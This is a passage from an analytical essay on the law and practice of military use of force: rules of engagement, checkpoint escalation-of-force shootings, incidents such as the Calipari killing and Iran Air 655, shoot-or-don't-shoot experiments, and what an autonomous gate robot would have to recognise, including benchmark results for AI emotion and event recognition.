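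A fighter who clearly surrenders, falls into enemy hands or is too badly wounded to resist is hors de combat and protected from attack, unless the fighter then commits a hostile act or tries to escape. A fighter who runs away without surrendering is not protected.

Corn describes a case in which senior officers overlooked this. Michael Behenna, a US Army lieutenant in Iraq, was supposed to take a detainee home and release him for lack of evidence. Instead, Behenna drove him into the desert, questioned him at gunpoint and shot him. He claimed self-defence, testifying that the man had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the pistol. A court martial convicted him in 2009, and a military appeals court held that he had lost the right to self-defence by unlawfully threatening the man with deadly force. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals then asked the Supreme Court to step in, objecting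 that the courts had judged a soldier in a combat zone as they would judge someone in a bar fight at home. But the man was a prisoner, and the war gave Behenna no more right to kill him than a prison guard would have had in the United States.

### Status, conduct and the standing rules of engagement

Soldiers can use status-based force against an enemy fighter, which means they only have to establish that the person belongs to the enemy force. Police use conduct-based force, in response to what a person does. US troops use both kinds, and their standing rules of engagement authorize each separately.

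The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy of those rules under a freedom of information request. The status-based authority lets American troops engage members of a force without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent, once a competent US authority has declared that force hostile. The declaration can cover soldiers, paramilitaries, terrorists and civilians, although the law of armed conflict still limits whom the troops may attack. The department blacked out the passage on who may make the declaration.

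The conduct-based authority is self-defence, which applies in every operation, whether or not there is a war. It begins with a hostile act or hostile intent and lasts as long as either continues. Like guards, troops should warn first when they can. Proportionality has yet another meaning here. The response should be strong enough to be decisive and may be more intense than the attack, but should not exceed what is required. For operations at sea, the department gives examples of conduct that may show hostile intent, but cautions that no list will define it in all cases.

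Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities do not fit neatly under either authority, because they lose their protection through their conduct, but a soldier may then attack them as a first resort. Corn gives the example of a man who appears to be preparing to plant a bomb on a road that no patrol will use for hours. He is not about to kill anyone, so ordinary self-defence would not justify shooting him, but the law of armed conflict might.

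Governments and lawyers disagree about how much a civilian must do to count as directly participating in hostilities. The *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes three tests. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to help one side in the conflict at the expense of the other. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts this guidance with the Pentagon's law of war manual, which relies more on weighing the circumstances of each case. If soldiers are still unsure after taking feasible precautions, the ICRC tells them to presume that the person is a protected civilian.

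Corn's main criticism of the standing rules of engagement is that "hostile act" and "hostile intent" come from the wrong body of law. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the forerunner of these rules in 1981 for ships, mainly to protect aircraft carriers and their escorts from a surprise Soviet attack. That would have been an attack on the United States, so it made sense to borrow from the UN Charter's rules on when a country may defend itself. Later versions carried the same terms over to every soldier. Corn imagines a soldier guarding a food distribution point who faces a mob of desperate disaster victims. The mob may be dangerous, but it is not waging war on the United States, and the soldier's position is closer to a police officer's.

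These terms then took on broader meanings in combat. Before the second battle of Fallujah in 2004, commanders told the Marines that no force had been declared hostile and that they could fire only in self-defence. But the same rules of engagement treated anyone openly carrying arms in the area as showing hostile act or intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. In effect, the Marines could attack a whole class of people on sight in the name of self-defence. A programmer could write that rule into an autonomous weapon that fires on anyone it detects openly carrying a rifle, and its owners could still describe every shot as self-defence.

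In Afghanistan, NATO had rules of engagement for planned attacks on people whose hostile conduct did not amount to an imminent attack. According to one military lawyer whom Corn interviewed, American units frequently avoided asking headquarters for that authority by stretching the meaning of "imminent" and calling the strike self-defence. Some units lured insurgents into the open so that they could claim self-defence. Coalitions add to the confusion because some countries use the terms "hostile act" and "hostile intent" for accomplishing a mission and not for self-defence (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009, *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*).

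Corn relies on interviews, at least one of them anonymous, and on articles by other military lawyers, so he cannot say how often this happened. He also accepts that the law of armed conflict would have justified the vast majority of these attacks without any claim of self-defence. He worries more that soldiers take the habit to places where there is no war. He reports that troops from the 82nd Airborne Division who arrived in Haiti for disaster relief in 2010 had too aggressive a view of self-defence because they had recently served in Afghanistan.

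Corn proposes a self-defence rule much like a police officer's. Soldiers could use deadly force only when strictly necessary, as a last resort, against violence likely to cause death or grievous injury. Merely obstructing a mission would no longer justify it. He acknowledges that restrictive rules also carry a risk. After a car bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983, a Pentagon commission concluded that the rules of engagement had contributed to a mindset that left the Marines less ready for such an attack. But a separate authority to attack people who take part in hostilities would cover the man on the road in Afghanistan without changing what self-defence means in Haiti.

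### Must soldiers capture an enemy when they safely can?

So far the law of armed conflict has imposed no duty to spare an enemy fighter who could be captured instead. The ICRC argues in Section IX of its guidance that such a duty sometimes exists. It says that even against a lawful target, soldiers may use only as much force as they need for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. It objects to killing someone when there is plainly no need, but it does not ask soldiers to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy.

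The ICRC gives the example of an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an attacking air force. This probably counts as direct participation, so the civilian would be open to attack. But if the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest the civilian. The ICRC expects Section IX to matter in places under such control and to change little in large battles between organised armies.

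The idea was controversial before the ICRC published its guidance. The ICRC had consulted legal experts for six years. *Summary Report* (Melzer, 2008), the record of a meeting in Geneva, opens its substantive part with a chapter on restraints in direct attack. Many of the experts later withdrew their names from the guidance. One critic, W. Hays Parks, had advised the US Army's senior lawyer on the law of war for more than two decades. In a 2010 reply whose title included the words "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect", Parks argued that governments had never agreed to this limit and that the ICRC was bringing a police standard into combat, where soldiers could not apply it.

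Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, argued in 2013 that the law of armed conflict itself requires capture in a few narrow circumstances, independently of human rights law. He based this on the drafting history of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Michael Schmitt replied that the history did not support a general duty to use the least harmful means. He agreed that some of the people Goodman had in mind could not lawfully be attacked, but in his view this was because they were already hors de combat.

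Four other American lawyers, including Geoffrey Corn and Laurie Blank, argued that it is a mistake to ask whether a particular enemy fighter had to be killed, because a soldier kills that fighter to defeat the enemy force as a whole.

The critics more accurately describe the law as states apply it. The published parts of the US standing ROE, for example, contain no duty to capture members of a declared hostile force. But the two sides agree on more than Parks's title suggests. Both accept that soldiers may not attack a fighter who has surrendered or is helpless, and that soldiers need not sacrifice their lives to capture someone. They still disagree about whether soldiers may kill, for example, an unarmed fighter in a surrounded house who has not surrendered but has no realistic way to resist.

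A government can also order its troops to capture where the law would let them kill. Cole and colleagues explain that ROE may never permit more force than the law does, but often permit less. Capture can make military sense because prisoners can answer questions, and because the support an army loses by killing someone in a friendly town can outweigh the security it gains.

### One armed man in four places

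Suppose a man walks towards a soldier from 80 metres away. He has a rifle slung over his shoulder with the muzzle down, and he ignores a shout to stop.

At the gate of a base in the United States, the soldier is a guard and must follow RUF. The man has the capability and opportunity to kill but has not yet shown intent, so the guard may take cover, aim, warn him and call for help, but may fire only if the man raises the rifle to shoot. A machine replacing the guard would have to infer the man's intent from his movements, detect when it changed, and determine whether a warning or some milder measure could still work.

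On a peacekeeping patrol, the answer depends partly on the mission's mandate. Corn cites the ROE of the UN mission in Haiti, which allowed force for a specific list of purposes beyond self-defence, including protecting UN buildings and the peacekeepers' freedom of movement. The patrol may be able to push the man aside if he blocks the road. But permission to use force does not automatically include lethal force, which outside an armed conflict remains a last resort to protect life. A machine would have to make all the judgements required at the gate and also identify whom and what the mandate protects. Other rules would apply if the peacekeepers became a party to the conflict, and a camera on the patrol vehicle could not establish whether they had.

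In an occupied town, the soldier may be both policing and fighting. An occupying army has to keep public order, and the United Nations' principles apply when it acts as the local police. If nothing connects the man to the enemy, the soldier should challenge him, disarm him and perhaps arrest him. If reliable intelligence identifies him as a member of an armed group that is still fighting, the law of armed conflict may allow the soldier to shoot him without trying to arrest him first. Section IX would make the most difference here, because an army that controls the streets can often make an arrest. A machine would first have to establish whether it was policing or fighting, and the answer could differ for two men on the same street.

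If the man at the front line wears an enemy uniform, the soldier may shoot him without warning at 80 metres or at 800, even if the man's rifle is still on his shoulder. A machine would not need to judge his intentions unless he tried to surrender. It would have to identify him as an enemy, notice if he was surrendering or helpless (which is hard for a sensor), and hold its fire if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive. A commander could make part of that last judgement in advance by choosing a place with no civilians. Identifying him is much harder without the uniform, because he could be a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or a soldier from an allied militia.

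Now suppose an army builds a gun turret that recognises one enemy's uniform, fires at anyone wearing it, and reliably stops when a person surrenders or falls wounded. On an empty stretch of front, a commander might be able to use it lawfully. At the gate the same turret would be unlawful even if it never misidentified anyone, because a uniform is not a threat to life, and the turret neither warns people nor tries anything milder. American judges have considered a human version of this. In *Idaho v. Horiuchi*, a case about an FBI siege, a federal appeals court described rules that let agents shoot men who posed no immediate threat as "wartime rules", and called them patently unconstitutional for a police action. (The court later vacated the decision because the case had become moot, so it does not bind other courts.)

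The Pentagon also approves weapons differently at the front and at home. Under the standing ROE, a commander may use any lawful weapon unless a rule restricts it or reserves the decision for someone more senior. Under the standing RUF, a weapon that the rules do not already approve needs the Secretary of Defense's permission. A commander who used the turret at the front would therefore need that permission to mount it at the gate, unless the RUF already approved it.

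## How well do soldiers tell a threat from a harmless person?

Soldiers at a checkpoint usually can't identify an approaching driver by uniform, so they have to judge the driver mostly by how the car moves. In an escalation of force, US troops treat the driver's response to each warning as evidence of intent.

### From the first sign to the last shot

*Tackling Tough Calls* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) draws on interviews with about 50 soldiers, veterans, embedded journalists and other experts on Iraq and Afghanistan. Graham Phillips, an Army sergeant who served in Iraq, described what his unit did when a car failed to stop right away. The soldiers shone the laser pointers on their weapons at the ground in front of the car, which usually stopped it. If it didn't, they moved the lasers up to the windscreen. The next steps were a warning shot off to the side,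 then a shot into the engine block, then one through the windscreen.

The Army has taught a version of this as the "five Ss". Soldiers shout (or wave, or sound an air horn), shock the driver with a spotlight or dazzling laser, show their weapons, take a split second to look again, and only then shoot to disable or kill.

Units match each step to a line on the road and choose the distances to suit the ground and the traffic. The distances below are invented, but the times follow from them.

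| Distance from the soldiers | Step | Time left at 50 km/h | Time left at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | Signs, cones and lights | 14.4 s | 9.0 s |
| 150 m | Hand signals, horn, laser | 10.8 s | 6.8 s |
| 100 m | Warning shot | 7.2 s | 4.5 s |
| 60 m | Shot to disable the car | 4.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 30 m | Lethal fire | 2.2 s | 1.4 s |

Britain's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 53 metres at about 80 km/h. A driver who reacts normally to the warning shot at 100 metres therefore stops 47 metres from the soldiers, well past the line where they start shooting at the engine. The car doesn't slow down for the first part of those 53 metres, before the driver brakes. The soldiers need to see the car respond sooner than is physically possible, and the only real solution is to start warning further out.

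US policy explicitly treats a warning shot as a way to find out an approaching boat's intent when guards do not yet know it. The Department of Defense allows warning shots over water in defence of Navy ships only if the guards have no other reasonable way to determine the boat's intent without increasing the danger to the ship and its crew. The guards must also have a clear line of fire, use a rifle or a crew-served weapon, have certified training and act under competent direction.

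In the peacekeeping missions of the 1990s, soldiers began escalation of force after deciding that a stone-throwing crowd was hostile. They moved from shouting to shoving to a warning shot so as to use no more force than they needed. In Iraq, soldiers were shooting people who had never been a threat, so from 2005 commanders there used much the same steps to find out who was one. Some soldiers were still trained to wait for hostile intent before starting the procedure, although their pocket cards listed it as a way to find out whether there was any. A soldier who follows the older version gets no help with the hard part, which is judging whether someone is a threat, and probably gives the first warning too late.

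### What a warning is worth

How much a soldier learns from a warning depends on how rare attackers are. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 vehicles approach a checkpoint and one is hostile. The soldiers' first judgement catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Each warning then turns back 95% of the harmless drivers and 10% of the attackers.

| Stage | Harmless drivers still suspected | Attackers still suspected | Share who are hostile |
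|---|---|---|---|
| After the first judgement | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| After one warning | 5 | 0.89 | 15% |
| After two warnings | 0.25 | 0.80 | 76% |

The fractions are averages over many such batches of traffic. A soldier who fired on that excellent first judgement alone would hit a harmless driver about 99 times in 100, because there are 9,999 harmless drivers to misjudge. Most of the improvement comes from the warnings. An attacker is 18 times as likely as a harmless driver to ignore one (90% against 5%), so each ignored warning multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. A third would raise the share of attackers among the remaining drivers to 98%.

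The result depends strongly on how common hostile vehicles are. If only one vehicle in 100,000 is hostile, the share after two warnings is about 24%, with the same soldiers and procedure.

A worse problem is that the calculation assumes a harmless driver who missed the first warning still has a 95% chance of noticing the second. Veterans told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic why harmless drivers had failed to stop. One had faulty brakes. Others had no glasses, were drunk or disabled, had the radio on or a phone to their ear, didn't know how a checkpoint worked, or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. Most of these problems last longer than the few seconds between warnings.

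Suppose some of the five harmless drivers who missed the first warning are certain to miss the second too, while the rest respond as before.

| Harmless drivers who missed the first warning and cannot respond to the second | Share who are hostile after two warnings |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| One in five | 40% |
| Half | 23% |
| All | 14% |

In the last row, the second warning slightly lowers the share of attackers among the remaining drivers, because it turns away a few attackers and no harmless drivers. But the soldiers have now watched a car ignore them twice and will feel surer that its driver is an attacker.

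An Army lawyer told the clinic that when a car keeps speeding, soldiers infer that the driver has seen the warning shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. Any of these inferences can be false. A warning can also produce the behaviour it is meant to test for. According to NBC News' *U.S. Iraq checkpoint policies questioned*, a sergeant in the 3rd Infantry Division told Army investigators in 2004 that his unit fired warning shots at everyone, that cars then sped up towards the soldiers, and that the soldiers shot the people inside. The soldiers could not see who was in the cars. Some of those drivers may have been attackers, but accelerating is also a natural reaction to nearby gunfire.

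The obvious fix is for soldiers to use a different kind of signal for each warning. A driver who can't hear a horn may see a laser, and one who can't read a sign may understand a row of concrete blocks. Varying the warnings doesn't help if the driver has bad brakes, in which case the soldiers need distance or a barrier.

### The record in Iraq and Afghanistan

In early 2010, General Stanley McChrystal, then the American and NATO commander in Afghanistan, told troops by video, "We have shot an amazing number of people," and said that none to his knowledge had proven to be a threat. According to military figures in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010), there had been 95 shootings from convoys and checkpoints since the previous June, with at least 30 Afghans killed and 80 wounded. Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal* gives a fuller version of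 his remark, in which he said that over just more than nine months, every vehicle involved in a case where troops had hurt someone turned out to hold no bomb or weapons, and many held families. He added that he was not criticising the soldiers, who had to decide fast in unclear situations.

If 76% of the people who ignored two warnings were hostile, as in the simple calculation, around 72 of those 95 shootings would have stopped an attacker. That share must be too high because attackers were much rarer than one vehicle in 10,000, because soldiers often fired after fewer warnings, or because people who missed one warning kept missing them. The interviews make the last explanation easy to believe.

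The remark is weaker evidence about how many attackers the procedure stopped. The military would probably record a bomber who reached the checkpoint as an attack, not an escalation of force, and a bomber who saw the lasers and turned round would not appear in the records. Zero out of 95 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The United Nations counted deaths by type of operation. Its figures cover American, other international and Afghan government forces together.

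| Year | Civilians killed in escalation of force | Civilians killed in air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 41 | 552 |
| 2009 | 36 | 359 |
| 2010 | 45 | 171 |
| 2011 | 38 | 187 |
| 2012 | 14 | 126 |
| 2013 | 31 | 118 |

There were 205 checkpoint and convoy deaths over six years, about 7% of all the civilian deaths the UN attributed to that side. These totals exclude people killed by private security guards. The deaths mattered more than their number suggests. The senior NATO enlisted man in Afghanistan told troops that many detainees at the Bagram prison had joined the insurgency after shootings of people they knew. Oppel describes how a passing convoy in Kabul shot and killed an imam, Mohammed Yonus, while his two sons were in the car.

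The best-known count for Iraq comes from US field reports that WikiLeaks published in 2010. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, counted about 680 civilians killed in escalation-of-force incidents in the reports for 2004 to 2009. Soldiers wrote those reports, often within hours, so some of the people they listed as insurgents may have been civilians, and some incidents are surely missing.

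In Iraq, the US military reported a sharp fall in these deaths after it began using the procedure to assess threats in 2005. Deaths fell because soldiers warned people earlier and watched them, and so discovered that most of the people they were worried about were harmless, not because soldiers had become gentler with people who endangered them.

Dazzling lasers seem to have helped troops tell fighters from civilians. DSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, credits them with this, as well as with getting drivers' attention and reducing checkpoint shootings. That fits a finding by the NATO force in Afghanistan, which traced its escalation-of-force problem to how troops assessed threats rather than their choice of weapon. Such equipment is still uncommon, and the U.S. Marine Corps describes American forces as trained and equipped mainly to use lethal force or none at all.

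The evidence for stricter orders is mixed. McChrystal's 2009 directives covered air strikes, night raids and escalation of force, and the Harvard clinic credits directives of this kind with real reductions in civilian casualties. UN figures support this for air strikes. Checkpoint and convoy deaths changed little until 2012, when they fell, and then doubled the following year. The figures aren't adjusted for how many troops were on the roads or how much they were fighting, so even the fall in 2012 is hard to interpret. An order not to bomb a house when there is time to wait gives a commander a definite rule to follow, but a soldier told to show "courageous restraint", as NATO put it, still has only four seconds to judge a car approaching a checkpoint.

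The clinic also blames limited training and the hostile-intent rule, which is vague about how soon an attack must be expected to count as "imminent." Several veterans who deployed between 2003 and 2011 remembered little or no instruction on hostile intent. They are a small group recalling events from years earlier, but they served in many units and their accounts agree.

### Two inquiries into one shooting

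On 4 March 2005, Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer, was taking the journalist Giuliana Sgrena to Baghdad airport after securing her release from kidnappers. American soldiers had blocked a ramp onto the airport road to protect a convoy carrying the US ambassador. At about 8:50 p.m., a machine gunner fired on the Italians' car, killing Calipari and wounding Sgrena and the driver.

The United States and Italy investigated together, failed to agree and published separate reports. In the American account, the car came up the ramp at about 80 km/h. The gunner shone a spotlight on it, another soldier used a green laser, and the gunner fired warning shots and then shots meant to disable the car, all within a few seconds. The American investigators found that the soldiers had followed their rules and recommended no discipline. In the Italian account, the driver was going 40 to 50 km/h,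 no sign warned him of the position, and nobody had given him a signal he could recognise in time. The Italian investigators found no evidence that the soldiers had meant to kill Calipari, but suggested that tension, inexperience and stress had led some of them to react instinctively.

The disagreement about speed matters because it affects how long the gunner had to decide. A car covers 100 metres in 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h and in 8 seconds at 45 km/h. At the higher speed he had almost no time to work through his steps, while at the lower speed he had time to stop and look again. The Italian investigators could not determine the car's speed from the scene because the Americans had moved the vehicles and cleared away the cartridge cases before anyone recorded their positions.

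Both accounts of the warnings can be true. The soldiers may have given each signal in the correct order, and the driver, who was on the phone, may have seen a sudden light and then come under fire. The soldiers had also been at the checkpoint for over an hour, far longer than planned, because poor communications kept them from learning that they could leave.

### Iran Air Flight 655

People with more time and far better sensors can still mistake civilians for a threat. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system, and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military jets also used, only about seven minutes before the missiles hit it.

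In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. As it approached, sailors reported that it was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. The ship's recordings, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined for the Navy's inquiry, showed that it was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty found that the equipment had worked as designed. He attributed the error to stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data, in which sailors who expected an attack interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation. The displays also made the mistake easier to make, since an operator had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

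The ship's crew warned the airliner repeatedly and took its silence as a sign of a threat. But most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Others went out on the civilian emergency frequency, addressed to an unidentified aircraft, and the pilots may not have realised the warnings were for them.

### Shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments

Experiments can separate the effects of fear, tiredness and bad information on the decision to shoot, which investigators can rarely do after a real shooting. The subjects are usually police officers or students instead of soldiers.

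In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans showed 36 Dutch police officers videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered. In one condition, a small cannon could fire plastic bullets back at the officers. When the cannon was on, the officers mistakenly shot more of the suspects who were surrendering, and their aim got worse. Their eye movements hardly changed, so they seem to have made more mistakes because they more strongly expected suspects to shoot.

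In 2001, Rolf Larsen tested the effect of tiredness on Norwegian officer cadets. After days of a combat course with almost no sleep, the cadets were ordered to fire on what they had been told were dummies. The targets were living people, and Larsen had made the weapons harmless. More than half of the cadets pulled the trigger. They were obeying an order as well as misjudging a target, so the result does not measure perception alone, but it is one of the few experiments on soldiers in conditions close to those in the field.

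Many studies have tested whether race affects decisions to shoot, and their results conflict. In the usual task, a person at a screen has under a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" as Black and white men appear holding guns or harmless objects. Mekawi and Bresin (2015) combined 42 such studies and found small effects. Participants were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones (by 0.13 standard deviations), slower to hold fire on unarmed Black targets than on unarmed white ones (0.11), and readier to shoot Black targets overall (0.19). Correll and colleagues (2007) found that police officers showed the bias in their reaction times but, unlike ordinary citizens, mostly not in whom they shot. James, James and Vila (2016) tested 80 officers in a more realistic simulator and found the reverse: the officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects and less likely to shoot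 unarmed ones. Officers who know they are being watched may be extra careful, so the simulator results do not disprove the others. None of these findings can be applied directly to Iraq, where most soldiers and most drivers also differed in language, dress and religion.

Bad information had a much larger effect than race in these experiments. Taylor (2020) sent 306 police officers into a simulated call in which a man pulls out a phone. When the dispatcher had told officers that the man seemed to be holding a gun, 62% shot him. When the dispatcher had given no such detail, 28% did, and when the dispatcher had correctly mentioned a phone, 6% did. The soldiers in Gibraltar who had been told that there was definitely a bomb were in much the same position as the officers who had been told about a gun.

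Training may reduce such errors. Young adults shot fewer civilians in a simulated shooting game after a few sessions of computer exercises in holding back a response (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015). It is unclear whether the benefit lasts or would carry over to real gunfire.

### What a machine would have to beat

Some of these failures come from human limits that software doesn't have, such as fatigue and fear. A program reading the altitude data on the *Vincennes* would easily have detected that the airliner was climbing. Software also doesn't need to fire early to save its own life.

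A machine would share other failures with soldiers. A camera cannot detect worn brake pads or a driver's missing glasses any better than a soldier can, and a program that counts ignored warnings as independent evidence would make the 76% mistake every time, wherever an army used it. A false report of a gun could mislead a machine as much as it misled Taylor's officers. Because attackers are so rare, even a machine with a tenth of the false alarms in the invented example would be wrong about ten of every eleven vehicles it flagged at first sight.

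McChrystal's 95 shootings can't serve as a benchmark for machines, because the published figures don't include how many vehicles approached those checkpoints and convoys, how many ignored one or two warnings, or how many attackers got through. Without those numbers, nobody can work out the soldiers' rate of false alarms or compare it with a machine's. A fair test would have soldiers and machines judge the same traffic, including drivers who can't hear, see or stop, and would count both the attackers each side missed and the harmless people it shot.

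## What would a machine have to recognise at each level of force?

To use the Marine Corps chart, a machine would have to tell the five levels of behaviour apart and physically carry out the matching responses. The table treats the chart as a specification for a robot at a gate. The robot has cameras, microphones, a loudspeaker, lights, pepper spray, an electric stun device and a gun, but no mechanical arms.

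| Level | Cue | Sensors | Inference | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The car stops and the driver holds out a card | Radar, camera | The driver is obeying | Speak, show text, raise the barrier |
| Resistant (passive) | Nothing happens after an order | Camera, microphone | The driver heard and understood the order and is refusing | Repeat the order in another language, flash lights, call a guard |
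| Resistant (active) | The person pulls away, shouts, runs or locks the doors | Camera, microphone, laser rangefinder | The person wants to get away, not to hurt anyone | Follow, block the way, spray |
| Assaultive (bodily harm) | The person punches, kicks or charges | Camera, laser rangefinder | The attack will hurt someone, but not seriously | Spray, stun |
| Assaultive (serious bodily harm or death) | The person has a weapon, or unusual strength, and moves to use it | Camera, thermal camera, radar, microphone | The person has the opportunity, intent and capability to kill or maim | Shoot |

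Some of this is easy for a machine. Radar measures a car's speed directly, so a machine that kept its readings could have settled the dispute over how fast Nicola Calipari's car was going. Machines can also watch continuously, whereas human operators who monitor video lose attention after a fairly short time, according to research cited in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026). The software described in that paper looks for faces, number plates, weapons, fire and fights all at once, and takes less than a tenth of a second per frame on ordinary hardware.

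Passive resistance is harder to detect because it consists of not doing something. The robot has to distinguish a driver who is refusing from one who didn't hear, and the two look much the same on camera. It also has to identify who is speaking. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested several AI systems on footage from British police body cameras. The best one got only 5.7% of the words wrong, but it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for example to a member of the public instead of an officer. A robot that made this mistake could attribute a bystander's threat to the driver.

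### A robot without hands

The robot lacks the hands-on options in the middle of the chart. A guard can take someone who is actively resisting by the arm, and can block an unarmed attacker's punch or wrestle with him. The robot can talk, flash its lights and get in the way, but its only stronger options are spray, the stun device and the gun. The six categories of non-lethal action that DSIAC lists begin with assessing and warning, which suit a machine well. If warnings failed, though, the robot would have to spray people whom a guard could have stopped by taking their arm.

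Giving the robot arms would only partly solve this. An arm strong enough to hold a struggling adult could also break a wrist, so the robot would have to sense how hard it was pulling and how the person was twisting. It would also have to put handcuffs on the person.

The gap is much smaller for cars. A steel barrier or a row of rising posts can stop a vehicle without touching the driver, and a machine can operate them faster than a guard can. A gate robot is therefore worst equipped to deal with people on foot, whose behaviour is also harder to interpret than a car's.

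### Temper

Under the Marine Corps' training outline, guards should read a person's "temper", or emotional state, and judge their "intent" from movement, equipment and clothing. Scientific support for reading temper from a face is weak.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for the common belief that faces reveal emotions. For a scowl to be a dependable sign of anger, they argued, it has to pass four tests:

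- **Reliability:** people scowl when they are angry.
- **Specificity:** people rarely scowl when they are not angry.
- **Generalisability:** both patterns hold across studies and populations.
- **Validity:** the people who scowl really are angry.

The evidence for anger and five other emotions fell short of this. A smile, for instance, can signal submission. Trobriand Islanders, shown the face that Western researchers label "fear", took it to mean that the person intended to attack, and confusing the two would be a very serious mistake for an armed guard.

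*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which found that the expected facial expression appeared in about 22% of the episodes in which people felt the emotion. A camera system that recognised those expressions perfectly would still miss the emotion in nearly four out of five episodes.

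Faces still carry information about feelings, though not as simply as many people assume. In an article published alongside the 2019 review, Cowen and three colleagues argued that people express more than 20 emotions, using their voices and bodies as well as their faces, and that researchers had been looking for too few patterns. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* supports their argument. The study used software to analyse 45,231 recordings of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. It did not test whether any of those dimensions predicts that someone is about to attack.

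Until recently, a standard test suggested that vision-language models, which process images and text together, could barely rate emotions in faces. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* that much of the problem came from the wording of the prompt. It required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to make up 22 more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with an expert and 0 is chance, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored -0.001 with that prompt and 0.432 with a different one.

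Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven other models one yes/no question per emotion and used the probability that each model gave to "yes". On this test, the models' agreement with an expert averaged 0.553, higher than the 0.468 between two human experts. But the pictures were computer-generated portraits, so the experts were rating how each face looked, not what a real person felt. The result also covers only the five emotions on which the experts agreed most, and anger is the only one with an obvious use at a gate.

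Emotions seem to be harder to recognise on moving faces. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.60 when choosing among seven emotions and 0.38 among eleven. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Google has since released much stronger models, and Hallmen and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat a low score as a permanent limit. However, the models tested tended to mistake rare emotions for common ones, and even a more capable model can't detect a feeling that doesn't show on the face.

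Most of the faces that researchers use are posed, too, as Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) complain in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*. A system that has learned from actors may do worse with a driver who is really frightened. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* reports that, in earlier work with Asian participants, software recognised happiness and surprise but had more trouble with anger, disgust, fear and sadness, which are mostly the emotions a guard would care about.

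A designer could reasonably leave temper out, because the chart matches force to conduct. A furious driver who hands over his card is compliant, and a calm one who steers at the guard is attacking. Temper could still help a robot decide how to speak, since an overbearing voice may turn a nervous driver into a resister. A mistake about how to speak does much less harm than a mistake about when to shoot.

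### Intent

Software that recognises movement is more accurate than software that recognises feelings, but it still makes many mistakes. Mustafa and Husain tested how well systems recognised 16 types of event, such as an assault on an officer or a person under restraint, in 27 published recordings totalling 118 minutes. They scored the systems with the same F1 measure.

| System | F1 (0 to 1) | Reported events that the footage did not support |
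|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own combination of models | 0.63 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.52 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 0.50 | 29.5% |

In the three recordings that consisted mostly of shouting or crowd noise, the best system's score dropped to 0.50. Confrontations tend to be loud, so a guard robot would need to do well in roughly these conditions. The sample is small and full of dramatic incidents, and some of the models may have seen the footage during training, which would inflate their scores. Systems also got credit for an event even if the start and end times they gave overlapped only loosely with the real ones. That is precise enough for reviewing footage the next day, but not for deciding whether to fire.

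Dumitru and Spînu report a much higher figure for an easier task. Their software correctly sorts 94% of short clips into normal behaviour, fights and vandalism, and delivers a result about every two seconds. In that time, the man with the knife in the Marine Corps' example, who charges from 70 feet, would cover half the distance.

Both tests measure how well a system labels what is already happening, but a guard has to predict what somebody is about to do. A program that reliably recognised stabbings would be very useful to a detective, but it would recognise them too late for a guard to prevent them.

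Agarwal and colleagues also retested the models with each video's frames shuffled into random order. Specialised emotion-reading software did noticeably worse, but the vision-language models scored almost the same, so they had apparently made little use of the order of the frames. The test was about emotions, but the same weakness would be dangerous at a gate, because a man drawing a pistol and a man putting one away can produce nearly the same frames in the opposite order.

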